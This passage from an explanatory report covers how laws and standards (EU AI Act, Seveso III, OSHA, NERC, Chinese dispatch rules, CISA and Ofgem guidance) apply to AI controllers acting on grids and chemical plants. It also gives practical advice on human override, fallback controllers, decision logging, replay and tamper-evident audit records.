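| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if people can oversee and stop it | Risk management, tests, logging, documents | Usually the provider itself |
| Seveso III | Yes | No specific rule | Safety management system; safety report at larger sites | National authorities |
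| NERC standard for remedial action schemes | Yes | Yes, after review of the scheme | Design data and failure studies | Reliability coordinator |
| OSHA process-safety rule | Yes | No specific rule | Written review of the change | The company, with OSHA inspections |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | No | They advise limiting it | Tests, fallback thresholds, logging | Nobody |

### When a controller is a "safety component"

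The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). Whether a grid or waterworks controller is high-risk therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus.

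A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk class just by calling its controller an energy saver. Suppose an AI at a waterworks adjusts the chlorine dose to save chlorine. A wrong dose could make people ill, so the controller looks like a safety component. If a separate analyser stops the dosing pump at a fixed limit, the company can argue that an AI failure alone would endanger nobody. The new definition leaves unclear whether the company may take the analyser into account.

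The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that separate safeguards affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A tool that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk either if the core safety functions are separate. But both tools only supply information. A system that adjusts traffic lights by itself is high-risk, and it is more like an autonomous grid controller than a forecasting tool is.

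None of the Commission's electricity examples is a controller that sends setpoints on its own. One example, a tool that warns a control room of likely outages, is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. The examples also seem to conflict. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it passes the anomalies to an operator to check, and many control-room tools do both.

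Recital 55 of the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. This fits a fire alarm better than the controller that runs the process, so a company could argue that its main controller is not a safety component. That argument looks weaker after the Omnibus, because the articles now expressly include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a recital cannot override an article.

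Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether an AI system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if the company using it is officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same battery controller could then be high-risk at one company but not at its neighbour, even though a wrong setpoint would do the same damage at both.

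These interpretations could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Until the position is clearer, the hazard analysis is the best guide to classification. If it relies on the AI or on an alert operator to prevent injuries, the company should plan for the high-risk duties. If independent equipment prevents them, the company has a reasonable case for the lower class and should document that case.

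### The new dates and existing controllers

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as pressure equipment, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the supporting technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another delay.

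A high-risk controller already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The test is when the first unit of a type and model entered the market or went into service. According to the recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, a supplier may keep selling units of an unchanged design without meeting the new duties.

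This gives companies a reason to install a controller early and then avoid improving it. A supplier that puts a battery controller into service in November 2027 could install identical ones for years under the old rules, but a significant redesign that made them safer would bring the full duties. The rule spares companies from redoing paperwork for equipment that works, but it could also keep weaker designs in use.

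Retraining is harder to judge because the Omnibus ties the exemption to an unchanged design, and new weights can change a controller's behaviour even when the software around it stays the same. Article 43 partly addresses this for systems that have already passed an assessment under the Act. If such a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. This resembles approving a training procedure instead of each version, and it has the same weakness.

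### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk controller

The Omnibus did not change the main technical duties set in 2024. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act does not set a failure rate, so the provider has to justify its own. For an industrial controller, the protection-layer calculation is an obvious starting point.

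Article 14 is the most important article for autonomy. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not require them to approve each action. It generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for power grids.

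Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For a battery that can overload a line within seconds, it must consist mostly of limits set beforehand and an automatic fallback. A grid is safe only while it runs, so it makes sense to read the duty to stop the system in a safe state as a duty to stop the AI and hand the equipment to a controller that keeps the grid within its limits.

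Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and may use backup and fail-safe plans to do so. If it keeps learning in service, its designers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. For example, a battery controller that learned only from hours when it had kept the line lightly loaded would have little data on how to handle a heavy load.

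Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for investigating a failure. The final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 was not published until 2026, and a fault caused by slow drift may go unnoticed for more than six months. A plant should keep its logs for longer and stop deleting them as soon as an incident occurs.

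A company that buys a controller has duties too. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That authority includes being able to stop the AI without first phoning a manager.

The buyer can also become the provider, for example if a plant buys a general optimisation tool and turns it into a safety component. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the original supplier must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Plants should check for such a clause before they sign, because without the supplier's help they may be unable to produce the evidence the Act requires.

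The provider of a high-risk infrastructure system normally does its own assessment, declares that the system complies and registers it with national authorities, which can investigate later. This is a rather light check for a controller that acts on a grid without human approval. A company that wants an independent assessment before start-up has to arrange one itself.

### Reporting incidents and explaining decisions

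Article 73 of the 2024 AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as the provider finds a causal link with the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties, the provider may have less to report under the AI Act.

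Two days is little time to find out whether an AI caused a blackout, since it is often unclear at first which of several controllers acted. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation. Switching to the fallback controller does not affect it, but retraining the model could destroy evidence unless the company has kept a copy of the old version.

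Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a decision based on high-risk AI significantly affects them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. If a high-risk system helps decide which streets lose power, a household that relied on a medical device cannot use this article to find out why its street was chosen, though other laws may help. Companies that use high-risk AI in critical infrastructure also do not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand.

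The exclusion is reasonable because a grid controller may affect a million people every five minutes, and most of its decisions concern voltages and flows. Planned load shedding is different because someone has decided whose supply matters most, and the people affected can reasonably ask for the reasons. A grid company could publish its order of priority without explaining each action of the controller.

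### Chemical plants in Europe

Annex III does not list chemical plants, so a controller like the one at ENEOS would not be high-risk under the infrastructure rule. It could still be high-risk under product law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this route, which applies when an AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. An AI that closes a valve to protect a pressure vessel could qualify. An AI that a plant later adds to its control room to save steam usually would not, because it is not part of a product that someone sells.

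The European Union's Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logging, oversight, quality management and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not move pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, so one plant may have to comply with both sets of rules.

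The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for machine learning, which apply from January 2027. An independent body must assess any component that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Manufacturers of autonomous machinery must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These rules could cover an emergency stop for a large compressor if it uses machine learning, but would not cover a setpoint controller that does not affect the emergency stop.

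The Seveso III Directive matters more for most chemical plants. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Operators need a policy for preventing major accidents and a system for carrying it out, which must include a procedure for planning modifications. Larger sites also need a safety report. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review these documents and inform the authority beforehand. HSE and the environmental regulators jointly enforce similar rules in Britain.

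The directive has no special rule for AI, so the size of the hazard matters more than the type of software. Suppose a distillation column holds several tonnes of butadiene, and the AI may change the reflux (the liquid returned to the top) by 2%. If the hazard analysis shows that no permitted command can bring the column near its pressure limit, the company can probably treat the AI as an ordinary modification. If the AI may also control the heat at the bottom, the safety report probably needs a new accident scenario, and the company should tell the authority before the AI starts.

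### Managing change at US plants

OSHA's process-safety rule applies to plants that hold listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities. Before changing its technology, equipment or procedures, a plant must follow a written management-of-change procedure. This must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train affected staff before start-up.

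The company reviews the change without needing OSHA's approval, though OSHA may inspect the review later. The plant must also repeat its hazard analysis at least every five years and audit its compliance at least every three. It must begin investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that meets the original design specification. A plant can replace a worn pump with an identical one without a review. A company would have a weak case for calling a retrained model a replacement in kind, even if its inputs, outputs and limits were the same, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere within those limits. The case would be stronger if the specification included a fixed set of tests that every version must pass, but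 even then a short review takes little effort.

An AI can move a setpoint within its approved limits without a new review each time, because operators do the same every day. Widening those limits does require a review, so the plant should record them in its operating procedures. If they are only in the AI's settings file, a software engineer could widen them without realising that the change needs a review.

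### Operators' authority on North American grids

NERC's standards apply to the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the federal energy regulator can fine companies that break them. Local distribution networks generally fall under state or provincial rules. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is non-binding guidance.

The binding standards put people in charge of the control room. A grid operator must staff its real-time positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. NERC defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. On a plain reading, an AI agent that phones a power station and orders it to stop has not given an Operating Instruction, because the agent is not one of the operating personnel.

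That still allows automatic control, since generators already follow signals from automatic generation control. An AI could calculate such signals if the company remains responsible for the result and its certified operators can step in. But the definition makes it hard to replace the people who give orders in unusual situations, which seems right for now.

Cybersecurity standards also affect where the AI can run. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A controller that sends setpoints every five minutes could easily fall under these standards. The company would then have to control access to the system and document changes to its software, which is harder if the model runs on a supplier's cloud servers.

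### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

Remedial action schemes, the prearranged responses to specified outages, are the best existing model for granting authority to a machine on a grid. No operator approves each action, but other engineers review the scheme before it goes into service. NERC's standard PRC-012-2 sets out the process:

1. The owner sends the design, its purpose and the supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees grid reliability across a wide area.
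2. The coordinator reviews them, normally within four months, and lists any problems.
3. The owner solves the problems and obtains the coordinator's approval before switching the scheme on.
4. Planners re-examine the scheme at least every five years, including how it interacts with other automatic systems.
5. The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if a failure could do only limited harm.
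6. If the scheme acts, or fails to act when it should, the owner analyses what happened within 120 days and corrects any fault.

Planners must also check what happens if a single component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, unless the scheme has limited impact. The grid must remain stable, and no equipment may exceed its applicable rating. The battery with the stuck meter would fail this test with only the recomputed limit, which let the line exceed its rating. It would pass with the additional fixed limit.

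The process would suit a learned controller because the reviewer comes from outside the project, has authority to refuse, and considers the effects of a failure as well as the intended action. The company must also examine each real operation, even a successful one, which produces evidence about rare events that months of uneventful running cannot provide.

But the standard assumes a fixed design. NERC defines these schemes as responding to predetermined conditions, and owners can list the conditions and actions for the reviewer. They could do this for a short decision tree, but for a neural network that reacts to thousands of combinations of conditions, they could list only the limits and the test results. A scheme also needs a new review when its function changes. The Jiangsu team retrained its models twice a week, so it would have produced about 35 new versions during one four-month review.

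Many AI controllers would also fall outside the definition, which excludes ordinary generator controls, including automatic generation control, and some local voltage equipment. An AI that adjusts generators to save money could therefore be exempt from this review even if a wrong command would overload a line. A grid company could still voluntarily apply the same process to any AI controller that can change flows on important lines. The review would be slow, but it could cover the operating envelope and the run-time check, which change less often than the model.

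The EU's guideline on transmission system operation similarly requires grid operators to assess what happens if such a scheme works incorrectly, and to coordinate the scheme with any neighbouring operators it affects.

### Dispatch rules in China

China's 1993 regulations on grid dispatch are based on a human chain of command. Dispatch staff need training and a certificate. The dispatchers on duty issue orders that power stations and lower-level control centres must carry out. Someone who believes that an order would endanger people or equipment must report this to the dispatcher at once. The regulations do not cover orders from an agent trained by machine learning.

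Cybersecurity rules for power control systems, in force since January 2025, require companies to separate the networks that control equipment from office networks. An AI agent in an office network therefore can't connect directly to a breaker. Installing it in the control network brings it under stricter security rules, but meeting them doesn't show that its commands are sensible.

The Chinese government is meanwhile encouraging wider use. A September 2025 plan from the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration calls for at least five specialised large models in the energy industry by 2027, along with at least ten demonstration projects. The plan leaves open who is responsible for a bad command, as does the public account of the Xinchang agent.

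### What CISA and its partners advise

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is stricter about autonomy than any of the binding rules described here. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that when AI directly influences a process, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

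The agencies advise limits rather than a ban, and they accept that some AI will act on equipment. For AI that changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to give a person a chance to step in. On the tank, the AI could act alone while the level is between 40% and 75% but would need approval to raise it above 75%. The operator would then review the few decisions a day that deserve attention instead of hundreds of routine ones.

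The agencies want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below required safety or performance standards. They also want incident plans to cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Owners who have followed the earlier advice on fallback will already have most of these measures, but they should include the thresholds in the plant's emergency procedures so that the night shift can find them.

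The AI should also appear in the logs under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine account. If an AI opened a valve through an operator's account, the log would show that the operator opened it, and an investigator might spend days questioning the wrong person. A separate account also lets the plant withdraw the AI's access without locking out the operator.

CISA and its partners recommend exploring models and tools that people can understand. They call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology, and they do not say what would be adequate.

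The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. This works for an AI that only advises operators, but closed-loop control requires sending commands back in. Google's cooling system, for instance, received its commands from the cloud. A plant can reduce the risk by running the AI inside the control network, or by accepting only setpoints that a local check has approved.

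The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new operating data to make them more precise. This may be good advice for models that detect worn bearings, but each update to a controller that acts alone weakens the evidence from earlier testing. The agencies also want models tested in simulation before deployment, and a plant should prioritize that advice when the two conflict.

This guidance is voluntary, but a plant can make parts of it binding on its suppliers by contract. The agencies suggest asking suppliers to disclose the AI inside their products, to report any sign that it can take inappropriate action, and to let the customer switch AI features off. They also note that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

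### Guidance from Britain's energy regulator

Ofgem, which regulates energy companies in Great Britain, published guidance in May 2025 on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to use AI safely, securely, fairly and in an environmentally sustainable way. The guidance does not add or replace any legal duties. A network company that lets an AI switch lines must still meet its licence conditions and safety laws, and it cannot defend a breach by blaming the AI.

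Relying on general principles avoids writing detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves a company without a clear answer before it acts. Two network companies could read the same guidance and reach opposite conclusions about an AI that sheds load, and neither would know which was right until something went wrong. For such decisions, a prior review like the one for remedial action schemes would be more useful.

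### AI inside the safety function, or outside it

Safety standards address whether AI may be part of the equipment that prevents accidents, a narrower question than the one the laws address. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. It also covers AI that engineers use to design safety functions.

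The report sorts uses of AI by how they affect safety. At one end, AI makes the decision in the safety function, for example when a neural network detects a gas leak from a camera image and closes a valve. In between, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At the other end, AI has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and limited what the AI can do.

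A controller that optimises production can easily be in the middle category. Suppose an AI keeps a tank fuller than the operators did, so the high-level shut-off has to act four times a year instead of once in four years. The shut-off is as reliable as before, but it now has 16 times as many chances to fail. To claim that the AI has no effect on safety, the plant has to show that the AI cannot make the shut-off act more often, for instance by keeping its setpoint well below the trip level.

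The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assess it. Technology in the first class, such as a small decision tree, may fit existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods to compensate for gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A large neural network will rarely belong to the first class. The class depends on the available evidence as well as the type of model, so the same network might be acceptable for one narrow task but not for another.

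TR 5469 describes methods and risks but contains no requirements for certification. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply requirements, guidance and examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. A supplier's claim that an AI product complies with TR 5469 is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a buyer should ask which safety function the claim covers and what failure rate the supplier can demonstrate.

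Putting AI inside the safety function requires much more evidence. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, 30 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the function fails less than about 1 time in 10, the threshold for SIL 1. SIL 2 takes about 300 such tests, and SIL 3 about 3,000. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied. A conventional level switch needs far less of this evidence because engineers know how its few parts fail.

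A conventional safety function is the better choice for a tank, a column or a battery, since a simple sensor can measure the level, pressure or current that causes the accident. The case for AI is stronger when no such sensor exists. A camera with a neural network may detect a small gas cloud that drifts between the fixed detectors, and a plant that refuses to use it because the network is hard to certify could end up less safe. The plant can connect the camera so that it can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. If the camera misses a leak, the plant is then no less protected than before, although false alarms would cause more shutdowns and risky restarts.

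## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

These laws require companies to keep logs but leave them much freedom over what to log. A practical test is whether an outsider could establish, months later, what the controller measured, what it proposed, how the proposal fared in the checks, what the equipment did and who could have stopped the action. A list of the commands sent to a battery would fail this test because it contains only the last step of each decision.

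### The decision record

CISA and its partner agencies give an example of an audit trail that includes timestamps, inputs and outputs, but it is for a maintenance tool that can only read plant data. When a controller acts without human approval, a run-time check may change its output before it reaches the equipment, so the record of each decision needs more fields.

| Field | Question it answers |
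|---|---|
| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen? |
| Measurements and their quality flags | What data did the controller have, and were any marked as doubtful? |
| Model and limit versions | Which network and which permit were in force? |
| Random seed and internal memory | Can an engineer repeat the computation? |
| Proposed action | What did the AI ask for? |
| Check result | Did the check pass, change or block the action, and because of which limit? |
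| Executed action | What did the equipment receive and confirm? |
| Mode | Was the AI, the fallback controller or a person in control? |
| Operator actions | Who was on duty, could they intervene, and did they? |
| Process response | What happened next? |

Here is a complete record for the battery near the loaded line. It is an illustration, and the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
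| Record | No. 48,211, linked to no. 48,210 |
| Time (UTC) | Line reading 14:04:57.2; proposal 14:05:00.0; command sent 14:05:00.4; clock error below 0.001 s |
| Measurements | Line 360 MW, good; battery 40 MW, good; stored energy 130 MWh, good; all lines in service |
| Totals so far | 60 MW of movement in the past hour; 50 MWh discharged today |
| Versions | Model 3.2; permit 7; network model of 1 July |
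| Seed and memory | None; this network uses neither |
| Proposed action | Raise output by 30 MW, to 70 MW |
| Check result | Changed to +20 MW. Range allows 60, line allows 25, rate allows 20 |
| Executed action | Ramp to 60 MW at 4 MW per minute, valid for 5 minutes; battery confirmed at 14:05:00.9 |
| Mode | AI in closed loop; fallback controller ready |
| Operator | Operator 12 on duty; override tested at 06:00; no action taken |
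| Response at 14:10 | Battery 60 MW; line 372 MW |

The AI proposed 70 MW, which would have put 378 MW on the line and used up most of the allowance for meter error. An investigator who had only the executed command would think the AI had proposed 60 MW. One such proposal is harmless, but a month of them would suggest that the model has drifted or was badly trained, which an investigator could not detect from the commands alone.

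The software should save the first part of the record before it sends the command. If it saves everything at the end, a crash after the command is sent leaves no record of why the battery changed its output. The software should also record cycles in which the AI did nothing or the check blocked it. The permit should say what happens when the disk is full. A battery should probably switch to the fallback controller after a few minutes without working storage, because stopping the AI does little harm and an unrecorded fault may be impossible to diagnose.

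### Clocks

The investigation of the Iberian blackout shows what bad timestamps cost, since missing recordings and inaccurate clocks left the order of some events uncertain. Suppose plant A disconnected at 12:33:16.2 and the resulting rise in voltage made plant B disconnect at 12:33:17.0. If B's clock was one second slow, its log shows 12:33:16.0, and B appears to have gone first. The investigator then has cause and effect the wrong way round. (The two plants and their times are invented.)

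A grid controller that acts only every five minutes still needs an accurate clock, because after a disturbance investigators have to line up its records with those of relays that act in milliseconds, most of which belong to other companies. Clocks set by satellite are accurate enough for this. For a controller on a tank that fills over minutes, an error of a second does no harm. In either case, the record should include the estimated clock error so that investigators know which sequences of events to trust.

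### Storage, and what to compress

The following calculation is an illustration. A controller reads 2,000 measurements, each stored as a number of 8 bytes. With a decision every five minutes, there are 288 decisions a day:

2,000 × 8 × 288 = 4,608,000 bytes, or about 4.6 MB a day

With a decision every second, there are 86,400:

2,000 × 8 × 86,400 = 1,382,400,000 bytes, or about 1.4 GB a day

If each measurement also has its own 8-byte timestamp and a 1-byte quality flag, the totals rise to 9.8 MB and 2.9 GB. The largest total adds up to about 5.4 TB over five years, which fits on a single large hard disk. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete a controller's records after the legal minimum of six months. But a plant with hundreds of controllers that act every second would need to decide which data it can do without.

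Lossless compression, which restores every bit, is always acceptable, but many plants already store data in a way that loses detail. Their databases often save a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, such as 1 MW. Suppose the price is low, the last saved flow was 371.6 MW and the controller then reads 372.4 MW. The database keeps 371.6 MW because the change is too small to save. The decision tree fitted earlier to the battery's network holds the output at flows up to 372 MW and cuts it by 20 MW above that if the price is low. An investigator who replays the tree with the saved value gets "hold", although the controller cut the output.

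This kind of compression also hides frozen sensors, because it removes the small fluctuations that distinguish a working sensor from a frozen one.

So the plant should keep the exact inputs, quality flags, proposals, check results, executed actions and operator actions. It can thin out measurements that the controller never read, and after a year or so it can reduce the process response to one-minute averages, but it should keep full detail for the minutes around a fallback, an override or an alarm. Model files take little space by comparison. A network with a million 4-byte weights occupies 4 MB, and the plant stores each version only once.

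### Replaying a decision

An engineer replays a decision by running the stored model on the stored inputs and comparing the result with the recorded proposal. Several things can prevent a match even when the inputs are exact.

A controller rerun on its recorded inputs may choose a different action if a new version of a mathematical library rounds differently or handles missing values in another way. Parallel arithmetic can also change the result. The processor splits a long sum into parts that finish in varying order, and the order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Real processors keep far more digits, so the differences are tiny, but they can still change the choice between two actions that score almost the same.

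Language models usually include deliberate randomness, as CISA and its partners note. Storing the random seed may make the output reproducible if the model runs on the plant's own computer. It helps much less if the model runs at a supplier, who may process several customers' requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore the output. The supplier may also replace the model without changing its name, so the version that issued a command may no longer be available to an investigator six months later.

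Engineers can design for replay if they start early:

- Archive the model together with all the software it runs on, and keep a computer that can run both.
- Fix the order of the arithmetic where possible, or state how large a difference still counts as a match.
- Save the seed and any memory that the controller carries from one decision to the next.
- For a language model, save the full text it received, the full text it produced and every tool result.
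- Run the replay routinely on a separate computer.

Routine replay is the easiest step to leave out. A spare computer can replay a day of decisions overnight for a controller that makes one every five minutes. If a software update has broken the replay, staff then find out the next morning, when they can still fix it, rather than after an accident.

A saved transcript of a language-model agent records what happened, but testing what the agent would have done with a different input requires the model itself. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether a product can run on the customer's premises, or without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Their concern is security, but the same arrangement would let a plant keep the old version of the model. This seems worth insisting on for an agent that may send commands without approval.

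Replaying a recorded decision reproduces only the controller's computation, so an investigator still needs a simulator to find out whether a different command would have prevented an overload.

### Evidence of tampering

After an expensive failure, the plant, the supplier and the operator may each have a reason to wish that the record were different. An attacker may want to hide a false command as well. A common protection is to chain the records together with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. Each record's hash covers the previous one:

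hash of no. 48,211 = H(record 48,211, hash of no. 48,210)

If someone changes the proposal in record 48,211 from 70 MW to 60 MW, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Deleting the record also breaks the chain. But a person with full access to the server could recalculate every later hash and leave a consistent chain, so the plant should send the newest hash to an outside party, such as the grid operator, once an hour. The outside party can't read the records from the hash, and a forger can then rewrite at most the last hour without detection.

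Hash chaining does not detect data that were false when they were entered. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. The office audits the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal power company. After one of the office's investigations, a maker of power equipment agreed to pay $2.75 million to settle allegations that it had falsified factory acceptance test results. A hash chain would have preserved any falsified results unchanged. A second source of data helps guard against this. If the battery's own meter and the run-time check each keep a log separate from the chained one, a forger has to falsify all three in the same way.

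Separate logs must identify the AI agent consistently. Earlier advice was to give the agent its own account, but when its commands pass through a gate, the breaker receives only the gate's credentials. The gate therefore has to attach the agent's identity and the record number to each command it passes on. If there are several agents, each needs its own identity. Otherwise, nobody can tell which one asked to open the line.

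### Confidential data and auditors

A complete set of decision records would be useful to an attacker because it shows which lines run close to their limits, at what hour, and which battery could overload them. CISA and its partners add that process data can reveal a company's activities and may remain in a model trained on it. Archived models therefore need the same protection as the logs. This is easy to forget when an engineer copies an old version to a laptop for testing.

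None of this justifies refusing an auditor access to the records. The company can send copies out of the control network through a one-way connection, let auditors work on them under confidentiality rules, and log who reads them. Giving auditors access does not mean they can publish everything they find. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *All Reports* list includes an audit of privacy assessments for cloud systems that led to two recommendations to management. The office withheld the specifics because they were sensitive for cybersecurity, so the public can't tell whether the problem was serious. A company using an AI controller could disclose more than that at little risk by publishing how many commands the check changed, how often the fallback took over, and what share of decisions replayed correctly.

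### What audits of utilities have found

Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities have. New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to order electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, and their policies and procedures, within 60 days, by mid-November. This is an inquiry with no findings yet, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit in a headline. Further reports will follow twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and officials call the effort one of the first of its kind in the United States. This requirement is close to the reporting that RAND wanted.

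The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That covers both a billing chatbot and a controller that operates a battery. Utility Dive mentions uses including customer service, inspections, outage prediction and drone image analysis, none of which, as described, sends commands to the grid. An inventory could easily list a hundred such tools and one closed-loop controller without distinguishing the controller from the rest. For each system, the commission should ask whether it acts without approval, which equipment it acts on, and whether the utility can reconstruct its decisions.

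In Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel asked the state's regulator in October 2026 to review whether AI helps manage electric, gas and water systems. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. Their petition also asks how much human oversight there is, which is more relevant here than whether utilities use AI. The attorney general's office knows that utilities use AI, but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

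TVA says it keeps a comprehensive inventory of its current and planned AI uses. Its inspector general audited the cybersecurity of the transmission control centre's network in the six months to March 2026 and found room for improvement, but that audit did not cover AI.

Audits of government agencies suggest that self-reported inventories may be unreliable. Auditors who examined AI at ten New South Wales agencies found that all ten kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed (IDM, *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*). New York's state comptroller found in 2025 that the state had no inventory of the AI it uses (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025). New York City still had no complete inventory in 2026, three years after the comptroller first criticised its approach (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for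 improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). Utilities may do better because they already keep detailed lists of their physical equipment, but those lists could miss an AI feature that arrives in a routine software update.

Once an auditor knows that a closed-loop controller exists, checking its records takes fairly little work. The auditor picks 30 past decisions at random and asks the company to reconstruct each one from the stored files, without help from the people who built the controller. If one decision in ten cannot be reconstructed, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one such decision. The auditor should also add every override and fallback from the past year, because a random sample will contain mostly routine decisions and probably miss them.
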